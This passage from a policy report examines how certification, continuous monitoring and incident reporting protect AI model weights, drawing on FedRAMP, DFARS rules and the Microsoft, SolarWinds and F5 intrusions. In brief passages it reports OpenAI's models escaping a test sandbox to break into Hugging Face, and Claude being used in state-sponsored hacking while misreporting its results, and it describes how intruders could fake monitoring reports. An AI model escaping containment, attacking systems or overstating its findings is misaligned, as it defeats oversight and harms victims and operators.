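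AI companies have been among the first to take part in FedRAMP 20x. The search company Perplexity earned the first Class C certification under the full rules in the autumn (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*). OpenAI's ChatGPT had one from the pilot, and nearly 100 products were in the process, including at least one from Anthropic. No 20x service had yet reached Class D. No provider has completed a year under the full rules, so there is no record yet of whether frequent checks lead to fewer break-ins.

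FedRAMP certifies the service that agencies buy, so a certificate for ChatGPT or a similar product doesn't show whether the model's weights are safe. Providers rate each weakness by its potential harm to those agencies. A flaw that let someone copy the weights without affecting government data or interrupting the service might therefore get a low rating and a long repair deadline. A regulator could borrow FedRAMP's intervals, but it would need a severity scale based on the loss of the weights.

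### An intruder with a valid login

Automated checks are good at finding settings that differ from the approved ones and software with known flaws, but a patient attacker can avoid introducing either.

In the earlier example, an intelligence service logged in as an engineer by intercepting codes sent by text message. FedRAMP 20x would make this harder, since one indicator calls for passwordless login where feasible and otherwise for a second factor that resists phishing, unlike text-message codes. But the attacker could instead take over the engineer's laptop and wait for the engineer to log in. The firewall rules would still match the master file, the software would be up to date and the account would have the access the provider intended. If that access included the weights, the attacker could start copying them without causing any drift.

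Some indicators are more relevant to detecting intruders. They require providers to persistently review their logs, keep a tamper-resistant central record, and disable or secure powerful accounts in response to suspicious activity. These measures might well expose the attacker if the engineer's account suddenly began reading terabytes of files at night. But a provider can show that it reviews its logs every day without knowing how many skilled intruders its reviewers would miss, so a review that finds nothing is weak evidence that nobody has got in.

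Monitoring still limits what an intruder can do. If an intruder creates an account, turns off logging or opens a new route out of the network, the scripts may detect the change within days. To avoid detection, the intruder has to rely on existing access, which makes the theft harder if the provider has kept that access narrow.

Scanners also miss unpublished flaws, because they work from a list of known ones. FedRAMP expects providers to also use methods such as penetration tests and rewards for outside researchers who report flaws. These can uncover new flaws, but a well-funded state may have found others that the testers missed. Other attackers can do this too. SC Media described a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a restricted test environment and used unknown flaws to break into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

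The time limits for repairs also reflect assumptions about the attacker. FedRAMP allows more time for flaws that outsiders cannot reach from the internet, which is sensible when most attackers are outside. An insider, or a state that already controls an employee's laptop, can reach many of those flaws immediately. Providers also have up to 192 days to deal with some flaws they consider unlikely to be exploitable, but a team of 1,000 specialists may be able to exploit flaws that criminals cannot. An AI developer facing such a team would need to rate its internal flaws as if the attacker were already on the network.

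### The provider writes the checks

A provider on the 20x path chooses what to measure, builds the tools to measure it and supplies the results. In its advice to providers, also called *Key Security Indicators*, FedRAMP says it is "intentionally vague" about what to do for each indicator because cloud services differ so much. It rarely requires particular numbers. Providers are supposed to compete by offering agencies better evidence.

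A company's engineers know where its systems are likely to fail, whereas a fixed checklist may lead them to measure what is easy to document. FedRAMP's review of the pilot praised the approach for freeing security teams from "checkbox compliance". It also noted that agencies gained confidence when they could see a provider's results over time, which a single assessment cannot offer.

The drawback is that two providers can report success on the same indicator after running quite different checks. In the firewall example, one might test every server from several outside machines, while another compares the rules on a sample of servers without trying to connect. FedRAMP allows sampling if the provider documents and explains it. An agency would have to read that explanation to judge how strong the evidence behind each result was.

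A provider can also report wrong results without knowing it. If its list of servers leaves out ten old test machines that still hold a copy of the weights, a script that works from the list will report that every server is correct without checking those ten. FedRAMP addresses this with an indicator that requires automatic inventories from authoritative sources, and the pilot rules told assessors to check whether the provider's tests covered everything in scope. These safeguards help, but the outside firm applies them only about once a year. For the rest of the year, the provider reports on itself, as a CMMC contractor does in its yearly affirmation, though with far more data.

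An intruder who controlled both the firewall and the system that reports on it could exploit the same weakness deliberately, by opening a port and sending back the old settings. The connection test might still reveal the open port, unless the intruder had altered the test as well. Faking the results would be harder if the provider kept the logs where the monitored system's administrators could not change them. An outside party that collected some of the data directly would offer stronger protection, because the intruder would have to deceive a second organisation too.

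FedRAMP requires independent firms to check that the measures exist and that they work, and it forbids providers from changing the meaning of the firms' findings. It also lets these firms advise the companies they assess, as long as the advice is unlikely to compromise their objectivity. That may lead to better checks, but a firm that helped design a script may be slower to notice its faults. Assessors in the pilot were unsure how much testing was enough, so the quality of this yearly check probably still varies from firm to firm.

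### Who reads the results?

Monitoring protects a system only if someone acts on the data. In GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026), congressional auditors examined eight cloud systems at four agencies: State, Transportation, Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration. For each system, they checked whether the agency had a monitoring plan, reviewed the provider's reports, used tools to find flaws, and reviewed access logs. The agencies had done all four for only three of the eight systems.

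The individual findings are less bleak than that total. Agencies showed that they had reviewed the provider's reports for six systems and the logs for five. Transportation met every test for both of its systems. Veterans Affairs had policies for handling logs but could not show that it had collected or reviewed logs for either system. The Small Business Administration had a plan for one of its systems but no evidence of carrying it out. State Department officials said they did not hold monthly monitoring meetings with one provider, and that the teams responsible had moved in a reorganisation.

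Most of the agencies believed they were monitoring their systems. GAO credited only the evidence it received, so some may have done more than they could document. The sample is also too small to represent the whole government, and GAO did not report that any of these gaps had let an attacker go unnoticed. Still, several agencies could not provide the evidence the auditors asked for, which was little more than proof that someone had looked.

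Other reviews have found the same problem. In 2023 GAO reported that four other agencies had only partly carried out continuous monitoring for some or all of the systems GAO examined. CIGIE, a council of federal inspectors general, later reviewed 35 oversight reports on cloud security from 2014 to 2024 for its *Best Practices for Federal Agencies to Strengthen Cloud Security* (2026). Ten had findings about continuous monitoring and 12 about agencies' oversight of providers. The council did not check whether agencies had since fixed these problems. FedScoop reported that the Small Business Administration's inspector general found for fiscal year 2025 that the agency had policies on continuous monitoring but had not applied them consistently. The agency earned the top rating for incident response, so it may have been better prepared to respond to an intruder than to detect one.

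Veterans Affairs agreed with GAO's recommendations. State neither agreed nor disagreed, but said it now had formal procedures for monitoring the system. GAO kept the recommendation open because State had not shown that anyone had carried out the reviews. GSA, which runs FedRAMP, did not comment on the report.

FedRAMP's changes may still help, since an agency is more likely to read one report every three months than a bundle of scan files every month. But they may also discourage agencies from asking for more. A May 2026 draft of FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) told agencies not to request extra information about vulnerabilities unless the agency's head or a delegate found a demonstrable need. This spares providers from answering the same question for dozens of customers. However, an overseer checking the protection of model weights would need the freedom to follow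 up a small oddity before it could demonstrate a need.

FedRAMP also plans to have software read the providers' data and score each service on how well it meets the rules, according to an earlier version of FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response*. A falling score could alert agencies that had stopped reading the reports. But the software would calculate the score from the provider's own data, so it would not reveal a server that the provider left off its list.

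## What does incident reporting add?

An incident reporting rule requires a company that discovers a security breach to tell an authority within a set time, whereas assessors and monitoring scripts work to a schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The company's report can describe a real intruder, the route they took and the data they reached, but the rule has no effect until the company notices the intruder.

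### The defence contractors' clause

The Pentagon imposes this duty through a contract clause, *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), often shortened to DFARS 7012. It defines a cyber incident as actions through computer networks that compromise information or have an "actual or potentially adverse effect" on a system or the information in it. A compromise includes a violation of security policy in which somebody may have disclosed, altered or copied information without permission. Lacking proof that files were taken therefore doesn't excuse a contractor from reporting. But because the definition covers only actions through computer networks, a lawyer might argue that an employee who copied files onto a disk and carried it home had not caused a cyber incident.

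Suppose an analyst at a defense contractor finds that an intruder has been using an engineer's account to open protected designs. The contractor then has 72 hours to report this to the Pentagon. It must also work out which computers, servers, accounts and files the intruder compromised, and examine other machines on its network that the intruder may have reached. It must send any malicious software it isolates to the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center.

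The contractor must keep complete copies of every system it knows the intruder affected, along with any relevant recordings of network traffic. It must keep them for at least 90 days after it reports the intrusion, so that the Pentagon has time to ask for them. Without such a rule, a company in a hurry to resume work might wipe the machines and destroy the evidence. The Pentagon can also demand further information or equipment for forensic analysis, and it may use the preserved material to assess the damage.

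Contractors must pass the clause on to subcontractors who handle protected information, and cloud providers that store that information must accept the same reporting and preservation duties. A rule for AI developers would also need to cover subcontractors and cloud providers, since much of the evidence may be on the cloud provider's machines when a developer rents computing power.

### When does the clock start?

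FedRAMP sets much shorter deadlines than the Pentagon, but they start running later. Under FedRAMP's earlier procedures, cloud providers had one hour after identifying a suspected or confirmed incident to tell CISA, their agency customers and FedRAMP. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures* (2026) reports that most providers were not following the procedures properly. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Proposes Major Overhaul of Incident Reporting Requirements, Solicits Feedback* (2026), FedRAMP thought providers often underreported because the rules were too broad and unclear.

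The replacement rules, in FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication*, require a provider to evaluate each incident promptly. The provider must report an incident only if it affects, or probably will affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customers' data. For incidents with the three highest of five severity ratings, the reporting deadline is 15 minutes in Class D, one hour in Class C and six hours in Class B. Providers that don't rate an incident must meet the deadline for the most severe incidents.

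These deadlines start when the provider concludes that it must report. A provider that took five days to decide and 15 minutes to report would still meet the deadline, but its customers would hear two days later than the Pentagon would under a 72-hour limit that starts at discovery. FedRAMP says that regularly waiting days to evaluate incidents does not violate the procedures, though customers may reconsider using the provider. Customers could see the delay because the report should include the times of detection and evaluation.

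The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require more organisations to report incidents to CISA once its rule takes effect. Until then, only federal civilian agencies must do so. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it and sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. The White House was still reviewing it on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). The proposed version would cover an estimated 316,244 organisations in 16 sectors (PwC, *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*, 2026), but many commenters wanted a narrower scope. The final text was not public when the law firm Wiley Rein published *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* in October.

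Contractors to civilian agencies may soon face a similar duty. A proposed rule would give them 72 hours to report unauthorised access to controlled unclassified information, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026).

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors' clause | Discovery of a cyber incident | 72 hours | Department of Defense | In force |
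| FedRAMP's new rules | The provider's conclusion that it must report | 15 minutes to one business day | Agency customers and FedRAMP | New 20x applicants since July 2026; other providers from January 2027, with grace periods |
| Civilian contractors' rule | Discovery of unauthorised access | 72 hours | The customer agency | Proposed in June 2026 |
| CIRCIA | Reasonable belief that a reportable incident has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | CISA | Final rule sent to the White House in October 2026 |

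Theft of model weights might not trigger existing reporting duties. FedRAMP's rules concern federal customers' data, and the Pentagon's clause concerns defence information, the systems that hold it and certain critical support. An intruder could copy weights from a separate research cluster without affecting any of these. CIRCIA may be more useful because it covers incidents in a company's own operations, but without the final text it is unclear which AI developers it will include. AI laws may also impose their own reporting duties.

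### How long do intruders go unnoticed?

Each of these reporting deadlines starts to run only once the victim knows, or reasonably believes, that an incident has happened. Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins, publishes the best-known figures on how long that takes. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time, from entry to discovery, of 14 days for the company's 2025 investigations, up from 11 days in 2024 but far below the 146 days that SecurityWeek gives for 2015.

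Espionage intrusions went undetected much longer, for a median of 122 days. The median was the same for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a hidden access program that attackers install on equipment that can't run the usual detection software, went undetected for 393 days on average.

Ransomware lowers the overall median because criminals who lock a victim's files must reveal themselves to collect a ransom. Attackers told the victim in 44 per cent of ransomware cases, the victim noticed first in 41 per cent, and an outside party raised the alarm in 15 per cent. But ransomware accounted for only 13 per cent of investigations, according to CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026). Without ransomware, the median would probably still be far below 122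 days, since victims also find many other intruders quickly.

Across all cases, 52 per cent of victims found the intrusion themselves, 34 per cent heard from an outside party and 14 per cent heard from the attacker. Without ransomware cases, the share who heard from outsiders rises to roughly 37 per cent. The remaining cases include both espionage and ordinary crime, so the share for espionage alone could be quite different. Victims who heard from outsiders had a median dwell time of 25 days, compared with nine days for those who found the intruder themselves.

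A state stealing weights has no reason to reveal itself, so the espionage figure is the most relevant. If a developer took 122 days to discover an intruder and three more to report it, those three days would be about 2 per cent of the total delay. An intruder sending out a terabyte at one megabit per second, starting on the first day, would have finished about a month before the discovery.

The length of the deadline has nevertheless caused much of the argument. An earlier draft of the civilian contractors' rule allowed only eight hours, and the Aerospace Industries Association wants 30 days. An industry source told Starks that 72 hours was "largely a policy decision" that officials reached by consulting at length rather than by studying what worked best. Moving from 72 hours to eight would save less than three days. A 30-day limit would do more harm, since other targets might go a month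 without a warning.

Even 122 days is probably too low, because Mandiant can measure only detected intrusions, and the most careful spies may still be inside their targets' networks.

### What can a late report still do?

One company's report can help another company find its own intruder. When CISA released a more detailed reporting form in November, Chris Butera, a senior official at the agency, said that what one organisation detects helps protect others. Mascellino explains that the form includes questions about insiders and uses standard terms for attackers' behaviour, which should help analysts connect incidents that otherwise look separate. The Pentagon's clause also lets officials share what they learn with organisations the incident may affect and with counterintelligence investigators.

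Such warnings could be especially useful in AI, because a state that targets one leading developer probably targets the others. If one developer reported a malicious program, the others could search for it before the attacker finished copying their weights. Warnings would help less against the most capable attackers RAND describes, who can build different tools for each target.

FedRAMP has made its incident reports less useful for this purpose by no longer expecting providers to report directly to CISA when an incident affects agency customers. It leaves that to the agencies. FedRAMP argues that providers can't know how much the exposed data matters to an agency, so their reports to CISA create noise. That argument is reasonable for customer data, but an AI developer already knows how much its weights matter and could warn the government directly.

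A report can also lead to a damage assessment, in which investigators try to find out which models an intruder copied. But many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. If one of them discovered an intrusion after 393 days, the logs from about the first ten months would be gone, and the Pentagon's preservation rule would protect only what was left. Kutscher (2026) warns in *M-Trends 2026* that victims may then be unable to tell how the intruder entered or how far they went.

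Some attackers also erase logs. Mandiant notes that a company without clear evidence may have to assume the worst and disclose it. An AI developer in that position might have to treat its weights as stolen even if no one had taken them. Mandiant recommends sending logs immediately to central storage and keeping them well beyond 90 days.

Investigators can also use incident reports to test earlier certificates. Suppose a company with a perfect CMMC score reports a break-in. Investigators might find that a control the assessors had marked as met wasn't working, which would suggest that the assessors made a mistake or that the system had changed since. If every control was working, the standard was too weak to stop that attacker. FedRAMP's reports should help with this because they cover the timeline and, once known, the root cause.

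However, the number of reports is a poor measure of security, because a company that searches carefully will find and report more intruders than one that barely looks. A regulator that penalised companies for each report would punish those that are better at detecting intruders.

### Reasons not to look

Companies already have reasons to avoid discovering a breach. A contractor that finds an intruder must investigate, preserve evidence and perhaps give the government access to its equipment. The investigation may also reveal that the company's signed affirmation was false. The Justice Department has used alleged violations of DFARS 7012 as grounds for False Claims Act cases, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). A contractor that never discovers the intruder avoids these consequences unless someone else discovers it.

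SP 800-171 requires contractors to monitor their systems, but they have some choice over how thoroughly they search for intruders. A manager deciding whether to hire more people for that search knows that finding an intruder could lead to a costly investigation. Most managers would also want to stop the theft, and an AI developer has a strong commercial reason to protect its weights. Even so, a reporting duty that begins only when an incident is discovered gives contractors little incentive to search for one. CISA can protect voluntary reports from public disclosure, which at least removes one reason not to report.

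After an alert, somebody still has to decide whether an incident occurred. An analyst who sees an engineer log in from an unfamiliar city might investigate or assume that the engineer is travelling. The Pentagon's clause doesn't define "discovers", so a company could disagree with the government about whether the reporting period began with that first alert. An outsider reading the log later might struggle to tell whether the analyst made an honest mistake or dismissed the alert to avoid reporting it.

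Regulators can reduce this discretion by requiring reports of suspected incidents, but this creates more work, and companies may ignore the rule, as happened at FedRAMP. The eight-hour draft for civilian contractors also covered suspected incidents, but the current proposal is narrower. The case for including them is stronger for model weights, because a handful of developers would produce a manageable number of reports, and a false alarm would do far less harm than waiting for proof while an intruder finished copying the files.

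Under its new rules, FedRAMP will also treat a "lack of reporting" as a possible warning sign. It must periodically review providers using this and other information, and give those without proper procedures three months to introduce them. Reviewers could compare a provider's alerts with its reports and ask why it dismissed some alerts, but this would miss an intruder who had never set one off. If an AI developer had reported no incidents all year, a regulator would therefore also need to know what the developer had searched for, how far back its logs went and which machines it had left out.

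## What did assessed and monitored systems miss when states attacked?

States have stolen data from companies that had passed outside assessments and from agencies that spent heavily on monitoring. Reports by investigators and journalists on three of these intrusions show what the assessments and monitoring missed.

| Intrusion | Time inside before discovery | What the intruders took | Who noticed |
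|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's cloud email, 2023 | At least a month | About 60,000 emails from the State Department alone | The State Department, a customer |
| SolarWinds, 2019 to 2020 | Up to 22 months | Emails and sensitive data from federal agencies | FireEye, another victim |
| F5, 2023 to 2025 | About 20 months | Source code and details of unfixed flaws | F5 did not say when it disclosed the intrusion |

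### A stolen key at Microsoft

In May 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government began reading the email of American officials who dealt with China, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to Beijing. They got in through Microsoft's cloud. ProPublica reported that FedRAMP had authorised the government version of that cloud, so it had already passed the programme's checks.

The hackers had one of Microsoft's signing keys. When a user logs in, Microsoft issues a token, a piece of data that proves who the user is, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone who holds the key can make valid tokens without knowing a password. This key should have worked only for consumer accounts such as Hotmail, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open business and government mailboxes too.

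Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. Instead, it stopped replacing its consumer keys that year, after a major outage linked to the manual replacement process. It had no automatic alert for keys that were too old. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, reported these details in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) and concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred".

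The State Department's security team noticed the intruders on 15 June. It had written its own alert, known as "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag any program that opened a mailbox it did not normally open. The alert had produced false alarms before, and this activity could have passed for normal, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft the next day.

The alert used a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence, which few, if any, of the other victims had. CISA later re-created most of the attack and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving entries in that log. The Commerce Department, which lacked the licence, learned of its own intrusion from Microsoft a week after State discovered the attack. Microsoft first dated the theft at Commerce to 21 June, but later found that the hackers had been reading data there since 6 June.

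The key could open almost any mailbox on the service, but the hackers used it on only 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. Microsoft believes they limited its use partly to avoid detection. Monitoring for large or unusual thefts is less useful against intruders who are willing to take less.

The Cyber Safety Review Board found that federal compliance rules did not consistently require sound practices for managing keys or issuing tokens, so an assessor could have confirmed that every required control was in place and still missed the weakness. Other cloud companies had better defences. Google, for example, relied as far as possible on tokens that it recorded in a database when it issued them, which would expose a forgery. The claim that the controls would stop a state was therefore wrong partly because the standard had fallen behind what the best providers were already doing.

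Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft of the key, including an insider and a quantum computer, but nine months later it still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained it. It suspected a link to a 2021 intrusion, when the same group had used an engineer's account to enter its corporate network, but it had no direct evidence. In September 2023 Microsoft published a probable explanation. It soon realised that it had no evidence for a central part of that explanation, but did not correct it until March 2024. Until then, customers could reasonably have believed that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw.

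A signing key is like model weights in that a thief can copy it and leave the original untouched. Microsoft cancelled the stolen key in late June, and the hackers almost immediately went back to phishing, but an AI developer cannot cancel a stolen model. The Board recommended that cloud providers log all access to such keys and keep the logs while the key is in use and for at least two years afterwards, with ten years or more for some valuable records. A developer that did the same for its weights would have a much better chance of learning what an intruder had copied.

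### A trusted update from SolarWinds

SolarWinds sold Orion, software that many federal agencies used to monitor their networks. Russian state hackers broke into the company as early as January 2019, according to Potomac Officers Club's *GAO Reports on Federal Agencies' Response to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange Breaches*. GAO reported that they later tampered with an Orion update, which SolarWinds estimated nearly 18,000 customers received. The hackers then picked a much smaller group to spy on, which The Washington Times (2021) put at nine federal agencies and 100 companies.

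The intruders got in through an update to a product the agencies had bought to watch for trouble. The agencies that installed it were following ordinary security advice to keep software current. The update came from the real supplier through the usual channel, and a scanner that searched for published flaws would have had no basis for flagging it.

FireEye, a private security company, discovered the campaign in November 2020 while investigating a break-in to its own network. Its executives later said the first sign was an unfamiliar phone registered for two-factor login under an employee's name. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained that the government's "multibillion-dollar" cybersecurity operation had not detected the hackers before FireEye announced its findings.

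The agencies lacked some of the expected controls. In December 2020, the month the compromise became public, GAO reported that none of 23 civilian agencies had fully adopted a set of basic practices for managing risks from their technology suppliers. Those practices alone probably would not have kept the hackers out, because the supplier the agencies would have questioned did not know it had an intruder.

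The hackers also exploited an old weakness in a Microsoft product. ProPublica found that one of Microsoft's engineers had repeatedly warned the company about it. Microsoft defended its decision not to fix the weakness, saying it had reviewed the matter several times. An outside assessor would probably have learned of the problem only if somebody who had heard the warnings passed them on.

Even after the discovery, most agencies could not say with confidence whether the hackers had gone on to do more inside their networks; only nine could, according to SC Media. GAO noted that agencies had kept different amounts of data, which limited the evidence investigators could collect. Six months after the discovery, the government was still working to remove the hackers, and House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022) warned that the hackers might still have undetected access.

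### Certificates for other parts of F5

F5 makes BIG-IP, a family of products that direct and protect network traffic for government agencies and most of the largest American companies. State-backed hackers entered F5's network in late 2023 through the company's own software, according to people briefed on the incident and quoted in Insurance Journal (2025). F5 had left the software vulnerable and exposed to the internet, against the advice it gave its customers. The hackers secured lasting access and then did almost nothing for more than a year. One of the people said hackers commonly wait like this to outlast security logs, which companies often stop keeping after about a year. People familiar with the attack blamed China, whose government called the accusation groundless.

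F5's website advertised ISO 27001 certification, an international standard for managing information security, for its global support and distributed cloud services, along with other audits, to customers worried about personal data. The hackers stole source code from a different system, the one on which F5 developed BIG-IP. F5 (2025) told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that it had no evidence of a break-in at the cloud services. The certificate for those services may have been entirely accurate, but a customer could still have assumed it covered more than it did.

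BIG-IP itself gained a certificate on 11 October 2024 under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, according to sec-certs. The certificate runs until 2029. When it was issued, the hackers had already been inside F5 for most of a year. The evaluators did not necessarily make a mistake, because they were examining a product and had not been asked to search the company's network for intruders.

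Frequent checks had a better chance in this case than in the other two. A scan can often find vulnerable software that is exposed to the internet, and FedRAMP recommends that providers deal with the worst flaws of this kind within days. But the scan would have had to come early. If F5 had found and repaired the software in 2024, its scans would have shown no problem even though the hackers were still elsewhere on the network.

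F5's security chief, Christopher Burger, acknowledged in *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) that the company's controls had been "uneven". F5 has since automated more of its inventory and patching, and installed detection software on the BIG-IP devices at the edge of its own network. Two outside firms, NCC Group and IOActive, reviewed its source code and the systems that build its products, and found no evidence that the hackers had altered either. That finding was useful to customers who feared another SolarWinds, but checking files for tampering can't reveal whether they were copied, because copying doesn't change them. An AI developer could therefore confirm that its weights were unaltered without learning whether someone else had them.

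F5 learned of the intrusion on 9 August 2025 and told the public on 15 October, 67 days later. The US Justice Department had decided in September that a delay was justified. F5 was meanwhile working with the authorities, but most customers did not know that the hackers had taken details of flaws F5 had not yet fixed. F5 knew of no attacks using those flaws, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw no sign at the time that the theft had led to break-ins at customers.

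### Engineers in China and escorts in America

The Pentagon requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens, US nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft, which maintains its cloud with engineers around the world, found a way to satisfy officials without hiring a separate American workforce. In July 2025, ProPublica revealed that an engineer in China would take on a maintenance job and send the commands to an American with a security clearance, known as a "digital escort", who would enter them into the Pentagon's system.

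Under NIST's guidance, anyone escorting maintenance staff should be technically qualified. One Microsoft contractor advertised the escort job from $18 an hour. The main requirement was a clearance, and technical skills were only preferred. The contractor's team of about 50 handled hundreds of exchanges a month with engineers in China. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the arrangement, said escorts would have no idea if a script with a harmless name did something malicious. But he thought an engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems, and that the escort at least provided "a recording and a witness".

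In June 2016, at about the time the escorts began work, FedRAMP authorised Microsoft to handle some of the government's most sensitive unclassified data. The escort arrangement lasted nearly a decade, and Microsoft maintains that it told the government about it. The company's 125-page security plan for the Pentagon from February 2025, which ProPublica obtained, describes escorts for "non-screened personnel" in a few paragraphs but does not mention that these people could be foreigners working in China. The Pentagon's technology agency accepted the plan.

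Microsoft had shown the escort process to Kratos, the outside firm it paid to assess its cloud, but not directly to federal officials. Kratos said its job was to determine whether a company had documented its controls accurately, and strongly denied that clients could buy a favourable result. John Sherman, a former Pentagon chief information officer, blamed the lapse partly on officials' failure to ask "the perfect question".

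An assessor could watch an escort at work and truthfully record that the control was in place. But the control would have been a poor defence against Chinese intelligence, because Chinese citizens can hardly refuse a direct request from their security services. Nobody has shown publicly that any of the engineers misused their access, but this is only slightly reassuring because the escorts often could not have recognised misuse. Microsoft said that it monitored the sessions closely and had other protections, including audit logs and an internal review of requests, which might have caught what the escorts missed.

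In July 2025, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Pentagon cloud work. Officials had approved the arrangement through the normal process and reexamined it only after reporters drew attention to it. In September the Pentagon banned the practice for all its cloud suppliers and required them to keep records of maintenance by foreign engineers, ProPublica reported. A law signed in December, which ProPublica attributed to its own investigation, bars people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to the Pentagon's cloud systems. It also requires the Pentagon to brief Congress on how well the controls work, first by June 2026 and then yearly for three years.

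FedRAMP's reviewers sometimes saw a problem and authorised a service anyway. For years they asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where it encrypted data in GCC High, a cloud product for sensitive government work. ProPublica found that they spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions without getting what they wanted. A second team reported a "lack of confidence" in judging the product's security. Yet FedRAMP authorised GCC High in December 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies, largely because so much of the government already used it. Microsoft says it supplied comprehensive documentation and never received the team's harshest findings. A regulator of AI developers could be in the same position if it began assessing a developer after its model had become indispensable.

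### How AI has changed the pace

The SolarWinds and F5 hackers relied on patience, but a state with good AI tools can also work quickly and attack many targets at once. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. At its busiest, the AI made thousands of requests, often several a second.

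Only a few of the attacks succeeded. Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, or presented public information as secret, so the human operators had to check its results. These errors came from a 2025 model, and newer models are considerably more capable.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September through activity on its own service, then closed the accounts and notified victims. A supplier would not see this activity if a state ran a stolen model on its own computers.

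Defenders also have less time to repair published flaws. Mandiant found that the average time between the release of a fix and the first known attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and to five days in 2023. Most of that fall came before AI could help much. AI now helps attackers work out a flaw by studying its fix, so the average is probably shorter than five days in 2026. A company that scanned once a month could easily learn of a flaw after attackers had begun to use it.

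Some attackers, like OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, do not need to wait for publication, and faster patching does not stop them. An AI developer facing such attacks has to assume that some will occasionally get through the outer defences, and arrange its systems so that one break-in does not give access to the weights.

### Blind spots and failure rates

These cases are famous because protection failed. They show that a standard can omit the decisive control, a certificate can cover the wrong systems, and an official can approve a safeguard without understanding it. They can't show how often this happens, since reports don't cover attacks that spies abandoned because an assessor had made a company fix its login system, or intrusions that are still undetected.

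Counts of reported breaches are not a reliable measure either, because companies do not discover every intrusion. Suppose a programme has certified 2,000 companies and 20 of them, or 1 per cent, report intrusions by states. If companies discover only three in ten such intrusions, states have broken into about 67 companies, or more than 3 per cent.

To estimate a real failure rate, investigators would need to draw a random sample of certified organisations, including those that had reported nothing, and search them all equally thoroughly for intruders. They would also need to search similar organisations without certificates to see whether certification made a difference. They would need to know roughly how often states had attacked each group, because a company with valuable secrets is more likely both to seek a certificate and to attract spies. Repeating the search over several years would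 show whether certificates became less reliable with age.

Such a study would be feasible for defence contractors or cloud providers, though expensive. We would learn less about AI developers because there are so few of them. Even if each of five leading developers had a 45 per cent chance of having an intruder, investigators using a method that never missed one would find none at any of the five about one time in 20.

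## How long can a failure stay hidden between checks?

A failure can be a control that has stopped working or an intruder who has got in. How long it stays hidden depends on how often somebody checks and how likely each check is to find it. A simple model shows how far the frequency and reliability of checks can make up for each other. Its inputs are illustrative because nobody knows the chance of detecting a state attacker inside an AI developer's network.

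Let D be the time between checks and p the probability that a single check finds a failure that is there. A failure that begins at a random moment waits D/2 on average for the first check. If each check succeeds or fails independently of the others, finding the failure takes 1/p checks on average, so the wait after the first check averages 1/p − 1 further intervals. The average time hidden is therefore:

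D/2 + D(1/p − 1) = D(1/p − 1/2)

Suppose an outside firm assesses a company every 36 months (D = 36) and finds 80 per cent of failures each time (p = 0.8). A failure then stays hidden for 27 months on average. If a script runs every day instead (D = 1), with only a 1 per cent chance of detecting the failure on each run (p = 0.01), the average is 99.5 days. The script finds the failure about eight times sooner, even though each run is far less likely to detect it.

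Better assessors can't close this gap. Even if they caught every failure, the average delay would fall only from 27 months to 18, because failures would still go undetected until the next assessment. Halving the interval between assessments instead would cut it to 13.5 months. Most of the daily script's delay comes from misses, so doubling its detection rate to 2 per cent would halve its average delay to about 50 days.

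Averages also conceal some very long delays. One failure in ten would escape the daily script for more than seven months.

The chance that a check finds a failure, p, depends on what the checker is looking for. CMMC assessors might find 80 per cent of missing controls, but they don't search for intruders. If they had a 1 per cent chance of noticing an intruder at each three-yearly visit, the average delay before detection would be nearly 300 years.

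The formula also relies on the checks being independent, and automated checks often aren't. A script with an incomplete list of servers will miss the same servers every time it runs.

### Will the thief finish first?

An intruder can copy a terabyte of weights (8 trillion bits) in about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, or in about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. The theft stays hidden only if nobody notices the copying during that time.

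If the chance of detection is the same at every moment and detection takes m days on average, a copy that takes t days finishes undetected with probability e^(−t/m). With m = 14, the 2.2-hour copy finishes undetected more than 99 per cent of the time and the 93-day copy about 0.1 per cent of the time.

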